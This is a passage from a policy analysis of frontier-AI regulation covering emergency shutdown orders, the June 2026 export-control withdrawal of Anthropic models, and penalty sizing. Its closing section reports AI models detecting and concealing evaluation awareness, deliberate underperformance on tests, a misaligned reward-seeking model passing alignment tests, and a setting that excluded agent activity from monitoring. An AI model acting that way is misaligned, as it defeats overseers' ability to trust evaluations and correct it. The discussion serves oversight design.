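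Only the largest developers have IVOs, but the Secretary can act against any frontier developer, with or without a referral. Normally the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and some form of hearing. If the danger is too imminent for these steps, the Secretary can skip them by explaining why in writing, but must promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

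The provisional order requires only a preliminary determination, but for a final order the Secretary must make a written finding with facts and reasons. At the hearing, the government must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose, in which case the department is reviewing its own order.

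These deadlines put pressure on the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the department hadn't decided the developer's challenge by 22 April, the suspension would end. A developer can make the suspension end sooner by challenging it early, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the decision. A challenge on 10 March would require a decision by 9 April, and the order would lapse a week later unless a final one replaced it.

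A developer can get an order lifted sooner by repairing its model. Each order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. If the developer finished the repair and applied on 20 March, the Secretary would have to answer by 3 April, and would have to lift the order if the repair met the criteria.

Except on constitutional claims, no judge may review a provisional order until there is a final order, so the developer in the example waits 43 days. The suspension continues during review unless the court orders otherwise, and the court can set it aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The developer has 30 days to appeal a judgment.

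The company would also find it hard to evade the order by copying the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it covers any model made by modifying the named model's weights, and any model developed after the order is served that was trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs. A small model that the company had trained on those outputs by 7 March would not be covered at first, but the Secretary could add it.

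For models with published weights, the order covers fewer copies than it appears to. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It probably does not bind a stranger who downloaded the model in February and modified it in April.

### What counts as imminent

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. For example, a filter that fails today creates a present risk even if nobody could build a weapon with the model's help until 2029.

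A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, since every risk already exists when the government discovers it, and that Congress put the power in a section on emergencies. A judge might well agree. The government would then have to show that the harm itself was close. Evaluators can rarely show that, and often the most they can establish is that they couldn't rule out a danger.

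Under the narrower reading, the bill provides no remedy for some serious findings. Suppose an IVO finds that a company has let a model run most of the company's safety research, while monitoring catches only half of the model's deliberate errors. Each month the company relies more on work it can't reliably check, though no particular catastrophe is approaching. The company would have to answer the IVO, but the Secretary might lack the evidence for an emergency order.

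Whichever reading is correct, the single-incident test also does not combine harm across incidents. A model could contribute to 40 separate attacks that each killed ten people, 400 in total, without ever meeting the threshold for deaths and injuries.

The simplest solution is to add a second kind of order for serious risks that aren't imminent. The regulator would give notice and hold the hearing before issuing it, perhaps within 14 days, and could delay a release or disable a capability until the developer fixed the fault. The European Commission can already restrict or recall a model over a serious and substantiated concern, without proving that harm is imminent.

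States might fill some of the gap. The bill's override of state law doesn't mention shutdown orders, so a power like the one proposed in California might survive, but developers would argue that Congress meant its own procedure to be the only one.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme within 60 days. Ten days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could use the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to reports cited in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. It couldn't check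 users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. It has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

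The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026): a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to authorise controls on remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive annulled.

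The letter followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work that Anthropic had tried to block. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the researchers had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that the US government, the UK's AISI and private evaluators had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a method that broadly defeated them. The Atlantic Council reported that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic's view of the demonstration in an open letter.

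The government disputed parts of this account. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler said another part of the department handled assessments. According to the Atlantic Council, an anonymous White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The government published neither the letter nor its assessment, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the bypass was dangerous.

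On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers can't tell what would satisfy the government next time.

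Critics objected more to the process than to the power itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Kessler confirmed that the letter was sent without a review by other departments, and said the rules did not require one. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

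A product used by hundreds of millions of people was off the market within hours of a report that a safeguard had failed. This was far faster than any European procedure could have been, because the process left out the hearing and the published reasons. But the report came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds competing models, and favourable results from earlier testing didn't prevent the shutdown.

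### The voluntary scheme and the threat behind it

The executive order that preceded the shutdown is much less strict. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it creates no compulsory licence, and it doesn't require developers to delay a model that tests badly. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) had warned in May that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

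After the June shutdown, companies had good reason to cooperate anyway. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a wide release on 8 July. Kessler later told Congress that developers who avoid the scheme now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

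That description fits the way companies have behaved, but the scheme is a poor template for a binding duty. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework in August without publishing it. They later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement that settled part of a freedom-of-information dispute, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers. A developer therefore can't look up what result would stop a release or how to appeal. The public also can't hold officials to the scheme if those officials learn of a dangerous model and prefer to do nothing.

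The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). These are the models for which a check before release matters most.

### Whether the bill would have prevented the June order

The FRONTIER Act has an exclusivity clause that seems written in response to the June episode. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's model wholly or substantially because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the federal court in Washington to block it.

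Whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. The June letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, so to use the clause Anthropic would have had to persuade a judge that the government's real reason was an imminent catastrophe, while maintaining that the model was safe. An official who wanted to avoid the hearing and the deadlines could describe the danger as less than catastrophic and use export controls again. Congress could prevent this by extending the clause to any suspension based on what a model can do or how well its safeguards work, with an exception for sales to named foreign buyers.

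Even if the government had followed section 8 exactly, the two models could have stayed offline just as long. A provisional order could have covered all 19 days, and Anthropic could not have brought an ordinary court challenge in that time. But the company would have received the basis for the order in writing and the criteria for lifting it, and it could have requested a hearing. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The public might have learned little, because the Secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

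### The price of a wrongful stop

If a model earns its developer $20 million a day, a 45-day suspension costs $900 million in sales. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so by that measure the suspension is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of an attack killing 10,000 people by about 0.7 percentage points. Preventing an attack that kills 51 people, just over the bill's threshold, would not justify the suspension by the same measure, even if the attack were otherwise certain.

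Lost sales are an imperfect measure because many customers would switch to a rival and lose less than the developer, while others, such as a hospital whose software stops working, would lose more. The comparison still shows why the power to restrict one capability matters. A complete shutdown is hard to justify for harms near the threshold, but blocking biology questions for a month might remove most of the danger and cost the developer $20 million.

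A suspension also achieves little if the public can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This was Anthropic's best argument in June. But if every developer's safeguards are bad, every developer can make this argument, so a regulator that finds the same fault in several models should restrict all of them.

A government that can switch off a model can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk when the June letter arrived. No public proof exists that the dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but the secrecy made the suspicion impossible to dispel. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. The James Madison Institute, which opposes the power altogether, predicts that any regulatory choke point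 will become a political tool, whatever its designers intended.

The FRONTIER Act only partly reduces this danger. A cabinet secretary makes the decision and must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but can ignore the advice. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, so the department can avoid the requirement by not publishing any. The bill would be safer if it required the department to publish methods and let a judge review a provisional order within days, under a standard that favours the government.

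The Atlantic Council's proposals would add stricter limits. The government would publish its criteria, and the export bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Congress would be notified within 48 hours, and an order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. Separating the testers from the officials who issue the order is sensible, but the centre is weak. It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. It has also stopped publishing its research, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The Council would also need to define the required evidence carefully, because demanding proof of "broad, ongoing harm" would prevent the government from acting before the first attack.

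Constitutional limits support similar procedures. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights are speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That means clear criteria, a fast decision and prompt access to a judge, with the government bearing the burden of proof.

### The price of waiting

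In the spring of 2026, investigators from Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that the investigators got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained usable help with planning an attack. They tried a scenario involving an explosive device on two platforms and an attack on the electrical grid on the other two. The investigators judged the resulting plans largely viable, though they also drew on other sources and their own experience.

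The tests support both sides of the argument. They show that delay is risky, because the public was already using all four products. But if any successful bypass justified a withdrawal, all four would have had to be withdrawn, which is close to what Anthropic warned of in June. The investigators also ran too few trials to compare the platforms. Their results would justify urgently demanding repairs and testing more closely how much the models added to what an attacker could already find, but would not by themselves justify an order to withdraw all four.

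Support for a power to stop models has since grown. Lau and colleagues reported that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The Center for American Progress also thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, though it fears how the current president might use it.

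A regulator has the least reason to wait for more evidence when the developer's next step can't be undone. If officials wrongly delay the release of a model's weights for two weeks, the developer can still publish them afterwards, but if they wrongly allow it, no later order can retrieve the copies. A regulator should therefore need less evidence to briefly delay a release of weights than to withdraw a service that millions of people use, and more evidence each time it extends either order. Section 8 already requires stronger grounds for a final order than for a provisional one, but it sets the same standard whether the developer is about to publish its weights or has been selling access for a year.

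## Setting penalties that outweigh the gain from ignoring a finding

A developer required to hold back a model might release it anyway. If it cares only about money, it will comply when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what it would gain from the release. A $100 million fine that a company has a one in four chance of paying deters only breaches worth less than $25 million. By this measure, most of the fines legislators have written for frontier developers are far too small.

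### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), or about $185 million a day. Outsiders can't tell how much of that it would lose by holding back one model. If it lost a tenth, or $18.5 million a day, and an evaluator had found a faulty filter that took 30 days to repair, holding the model back until the repair was finished would cost $555 million.

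The FRONTIER Act, the July text before the US House of Representatives, would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaching the evaluation duties and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. Over 30 days, the maximum penalties would total $30 million and $300 million, so even a company certain to pay them would save money by releasing its model on time rather than waiting. The penalties would exceed the cost of waiting only if that cost were less than about 0.5% of revenue for a breach of the evaluation duties, or 5.4% for defying an emergency order.

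State fines are smaller still. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has no rule that counts each day as a new violation. In the example, the company would lose that much in its first 80 minutes of waiting. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York also cut its maximums to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even the original $30 million maximum for a repeat violation would have been less than the company would lose by waiting two days.

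The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover rises as a company grows, but it is based on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), so a fine decided in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, roughly what a week's waiting would cost the company. If its fourth quarter matches its third, revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion, and the ceiling for a fine decided in 2027 will be $1.5 billion. The ceiling is higher relative to AI revenue for a company with other businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and 3% of that is over $12 billion.

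The table compares each fine with the $555 million the company gains by ignoring the finding for 30 days. It assumes a single violation.

| Law | Largest fine | Expected fine at a 50% chance of paying | Expected fine at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, evaluation duties | $30 million | $15 million | $3 million |
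| EU, on 2025 turnover | $138 million | $69 million | $14 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $300 million | $150 million | $30 million |
| EU, on estimated 2026 turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $150 million |

Only the last fine is large enough to outweigh the gain from ignoring a finding, and only if the company thinks it has at least a 37% chance of paying the maximum. If the chance were 10%, the maximum fine would have to exceed $5.5 billion.

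The chance that a company pays a penalty depends on what it did with the model. If it released the model publicly, everyone could see that, and under the FRONTIER Act the government would already have the licensed evaluator's report, so the company's main hope would be that nobody sued. If it used the model only internally, the government might never find out.

### What the calculation leaves out

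The gain from ignoring a finding is better measured in profit than in revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) put Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter at about 15%. At that margin, each day of waiting would cost the company $2.8 million in profit, so a penalty of $10 million a day would be enough if the company had more than a 28% chance of paying it. A penalty of $1 million a day would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it.

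The average margin probably understates the loss, because Anthropic must pay for most of its computing power whether or not it releases a model. About $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). But demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity that quarter and it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing, so a delay might have saved some of that money. Some customers would also have used an older Claude model during the delay.

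A delay can hurt a company beyond lost sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if this plan fails. A company that believes this may value a month's lead at far more than a month's revenue, and no legislature could reliably estimate that value.

Penalties can also add up across violations. A developer that shuts out its evaluator, ignores the report and publishes nothing has breached the FRONTIER Act in three ways and could owe up to $3 million a day. An emergency order also binds affiliates, so the government could seek a separate penalty from each one that took part. But a judge could set penalties far below these maximums.

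S. 2938, a bill before the US Senate, instead sets a minimum penalty. A developer that refused to take part in government testing, or deployed a model without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged that figure high enough to hurt even the largest companies. A million dollars was about 8% of Anthropic's average daily revenue that year but about 0.5% by the third quarter of 2026, which is a good reason not to write fixed dollar amounts into a statute.

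Damage to a developer's reputation can matter more than any of these fines. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that measures like the June 2026 export controls could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The company was preparing to sell shares when those controls took its newest models off the market, and Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that the offering added to the pressure on the company. An evaluator's finding can create this kind of pressure only if it is made public.

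### Tying the fine to the gain

A legislature can avoid guessing at the right sum by making the fine a multiple of what the company gained. American export-control law similarly caps civil penalties at a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An AI statute could set each day's penalty at twice the model's revenue for that day. In the example, that would be $37 million a day, enough to deter a company that thought it had more than an even chance of having to pay.

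This formula fails for a model that a company keeps for itself, since the model earns no revenue. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a better measure for such cases, the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The bill's penalties ran up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. A drafter using this measure should add a daily penalty, because a company that has incurred a single fixed penalty has no further financial reason to stop ignoring the finding.

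Ability to pay is not much of an obstacle to larger fines. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and a fine of $10 million a day for a year would take less than 3% of it.

### Court orders and permission to operate

A judge can enforce an injunction without estimating what a company gains by disobeying it. The judge can keep raising a daily fine until the company complies, and can jail the responsible people for contempt of court.

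The FRONTIER Act makes it easy for the government to get an injunction enforcing an emergency order. Once the government shows that a developer has violated an order or is about to, the court must order the developer to comply, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The developer can't use that case to reargue whether a final order was valid. The government could also seek injunctions over the evaluation duties, but the judge could enforce only what the Act requires, so the judge could order the company to answer its evaluator but not to repair the filter.

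The withdrawal of June 2026 shows how quickly an order can work. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), and the company switched off both models, although it disputed the reason. If the models brought in a tenth of its revenue at the time, their 19-day absence cost roughly $240 million. But Anthropic risked serious penalties if it refused, because wilful violations of export-control law carry up to 20 years in prison and the department can take away a company's right to export.

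Losing permission to operate would cost a developer far more than any fine in the table. The FRONTIER Act provides a basis for such a sanction by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the bill gives officials no express power to refuse or cancel a statement, and the specific penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day. Congress could let the regulator suspend a developer's registration for a particular model when the developer misses a repair deadline. Suspending the whole company would cost Anthropic $185 million a day, so severe a penalty that officials might never use it for one bad filter.

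### Prison and damages

Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order, or wilfully directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company can reimburse an executive's fine, but the executive has to serve any prison time personally. American courts have sent company managers to prison before, including Oliver Schmidt of Volkswagen, who was sentenced to seven years in 2017 for his part in the company's cheating on diesel emissions.

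Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person acted wilfully, which is hard when a committee made the decision and lawyers approved it. A signature makes it easier to prove. Since 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. The FRONTIER Act requires the evaluator's lead assessor to sign the assessment, but it doesn't require any executive to sign the company's reply. Adding that requirement would impose almost no burden. The threat of prison should still be limited to defying orders and lying, since engineers who could go to prison over a disputed test result would have good reason to work elsewhere.

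People harmed by a model can also sue its developer for damages, and a report the developer ignored would help show that it knew of the danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel system was vulnerable. The FRONTIER Act creates no new right for victims to sue a developer, but it leaves in place state laws that apply to businesses generally. It also protects licensed evaluators from suits over catastrophes unless they committed wilful misconduct, so victims would mainly have to sue the developer.

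Damages grow with the harm, but they work poorly for the worst cases. Victims would have to prove that the model made a real difference to an attack somebody else carried out. At about $13 million per death, the figure American transport officials use, Anthropic's $132 billion would cover about 10,000 deaths. A catastrophe ten times as large could bankrupt the company but couldn't cost it much more, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

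### Who sues, and how long it takes

These fines all depend on an official willing to act. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and New York's law gives private people no right to sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general could enforce the evaluation duties, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports. State enforcement is a useful safeguard against a federal administration that doesn't want to sue. But a federal case would put a state's case over the same violations on hold, so a reluctant administration could sue and then settle for a small sum. Only the federal government could enforce an emergency order.

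An evaluator's report supplies much of the evidence. It shows when the company learned of the fault, how often the filter failed and what repair would have been enough. The FRONTIER Act also requires the evaluator to describe any material limits on its access, so if the company obstructs the work, the report will record it. The company and the evaluator must both keep the unredacted report for five years, and the attorney general can demand it. If the company releases the model anyway, the evaluator can repeat the test on the public version to show that the violation is continuing.

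Proceedings are slow compared with how quickly developers replace their models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, it moved customers to Opus 4.8, and by the autumn it had released Opus 5. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company at least 21 days just to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A late fine can still deter a company that expects it, but it can't protect anyone from the model in the meantime.

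The same regulation, which took effect in August, retains the draft's faster tool, an interim measure that keeps a model off the market before formal proceedings open. To use it, the Commission must find an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 101* doesn't list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to punish the underlying breach instead. The final rules still don't define the periodic penalty payments they mention.

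### When penalties teach companies not to look

Heavy penalties could also lead companies to avoid learning about faults. Suppose a thorough test has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would delay a release by a month. In the example, agreeing to the test has an expected cost of about $167 million. If shutting out the evaluator costs $1 million a day for the same month, or about $30 million, the company saves money by refusing. It could also avoid a thorough test less openly, by allowing the evaluator four days for work that needs 20.

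Some reporting deadlines already reward developers for not knowing about incidents. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and California's 15 days start when the developer discovers one. A company that keeps poor logs will discover fewer incidents, so it will have fewer to report. A drafter could instead start the clock when a company with reasonable monitoring would have known about the incident.

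The most direct answer is to take the decision about testing away from the company. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to have a licensed evaluator at all times and lets officials demand extra assessments. The penalty for refusing access also has to be at least as large as the penalty for ignoring a bad result. In Europe, the maximum penalty is the same for refusing access, ignoring a bad result, and giving the Commission misleading information. Under the FRONTIER Act's evaluation duties, the maximum is also the same for refusing access and ignoring a bad result, but $1 million a day is too low for either.

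Employees can reveal information that a company would rather not record. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop safety staff from telling the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But legislators removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill, so it may not cover an outside evaluator.

These rules work less well for research that no law requires, such as an unusual experiment that a company's own scientists think up, and leniency is more useful there. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60, though the agency can still recover what the company gained from the violation. An AI regulator could offer similar terms when a developer finds and reports faults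 in its own model. Some developers would still avoid such experiments, because they would have to repair any fault they found and would lose money from the delay.

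## Making findings reliable enough to be binding

When a statute lets an evaluator's finding stop a release, a false alarm could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, and a missed danger could reach the public with what looks like official approval. A legislature therefore needs to know how often evaluators are wrong and whether they have an incentive to err in a particular direction.

### What tests miss

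Some findings are easy to check. If an evaluator gets past a filter in 30 of 100 attempts, anyone with the transcripts can see that the filter failed. A model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, is much harder to establish because nobody can test it in every situation it will encounter. For this reason, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests as proxies, and treats how well their results carry over to unfamiliar situations as a central research question.

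AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Models also increasingly identify their situation as a possible test, though this alone does not show that they behave differently.

A test could miss a serious fault if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, an evaluator will see the forbidden action in about 0.5% of cases, and there is about a 60% chance that 100 cases will include no examples of it. If the model never suspected a test, the action would almost certainly appear at least once in 100 cases.

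Evaluators can't rely on models to disclose when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that in AISI's testing, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be even better at concealing this awareness.

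The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that often reason about how a test will grade them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Because the ranking held up better than the scores, the result supports comparing a new model with its predecessor more than it supports setting a fixed limit. The finding covers only one kind of behaviour, though, and OpenAI was studying its own models.

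A binding rule could make test results less trustworthy. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on their own or because people had instructed them to, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. If a low score exempts a company from a burdensome duty, the company has a reason to tell its model to underperform. An evaluator would need access to training records as well as the finished model to have a good chance of detecting this.

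Evaluators can measure how much their tests miss by running them on models with known faults. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model that showed a strong tendency to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face break-in. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can notice tests and hide its intentions, and using the result to decide how much to trust a clean assessment.

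AISI already checks the monitor it uses to detect cheating against examples its staff have identified by hand, and treats the cheating rates it detects as lower bounds. A statute could require every evaluator to do something similar. A clean result would then release a company from a duty only if the evaluator had published how many planted faults its test caught. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a good score could overstate how well the test finds natural faults.

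Some results are useful but not reliable enough to justify stopping a release. In one set of tests, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage attempts in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. AISI urged caution because the tests covered few kinds of misbehaviour and models were increasingly aware of being tested. A regulator could reasonably demand a closer examination over a difference like this, but it would have trouble defending an order to halt sales.

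Evaluators can also miss flaws because their access is limited. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that METR found that changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's activity and exclude it from monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who could only send questions to the model would have had almost no chance of finding it.

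Evaluators can lack adequate access even when they work on site at a company. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A rule should treat an assessment with gaps like these as incomplete, so that a company can't obtain a clean result by withholding what the evaluator needs.

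### Why most alarms about a rare danger are false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose evaluators examine 1,000 model versions, ten of which have a hidden dangerous tendency. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, it will flag nine dangerous versions and about 50 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
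|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

The test is right about 95% of the time, but only nine of its 59 alarms are correct. If each alarm stopped a release, about 50 safe versions would stay off the market.

The same test would be far more convincing if the fault were common. If 300 of the 1,000 versions were dangerous, the test would flag 270 of them and wrongly flag 35 safe ones, so almost nine alarms in ten would be right. Weak filters are probably closer to this case, and an evaluator can also prove a successful attack by showing what the model wrote. Hidden intentions are probably closer to the rare case, and the evidence for them is less direct. A legislature therefore has good reason to attach automatic consequences to findings of weak filters before findings of hidden intentions.

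A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a different evaluator retests the 59 flagged versions with an equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first test's. It would confirm about eight of the nine real dangers and repeat only two or three of the false alarms, so about three-quarters of the confirmed alarms would be right. But the evaluators would now miss two dangerous versions instead of one.

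A second test works only if the two evaluators tend to make different mistakes. If a model behaves well because it recognises the first test, it may well recognise a similar second one. The second evaluator should therefore use a different method and not know the first result. The company should hold the release until the second test is finished, since that test is meant to shorten mistaken holds, and releasing the model sooner could let a dangerous one out.

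Models that recognise tests could also make a clean result nearly worthless. In the original example, a clean result reduces the chance that a version is dangerous from 1% to about 0.11%. If dangerous versions behaved so well during tests that evaluators caught only one in ten of them, the chance would fall only to about 0.95%. A company could then truthfully announce that its model had passed, but the public would have learned almost nothing about whether it was dangerous.

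### Who chooses and pays

Better methods do not help if an evaluator has a reason to report something other than what it found. Developers generally choose their evaluators and decide what they can examine. Some evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can now publish more freely, but they still need the companies' consent to be there.

Evaluators depend on access as well as money. OpenAI did not pay METR or Redwood Research for their investigation, but an organisation that studies frontier models can't do much without access to them. If one evaluator writes a harsh report and the developer invites a milder one next time, other evaluators will notice. People who spend months inside a company may also become friends with the staff, or hope to work there.

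The FRONTIER Act would not change this much. The July text before the US House of Representatives lets each very large developer choose which licensed evaluator (IVO) to hire, and nothing in the section on IVOs stops the developer from switching after a bad report. The bill bars the yearly compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting payment that depends on the result. It has no such rule for IVOs, whose findings matter more, and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Those regulations must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue, and could also ban payment that depends on the result. Congress's watchdog would report each year on the independence of IVOs.

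### The auditors of Gujarat

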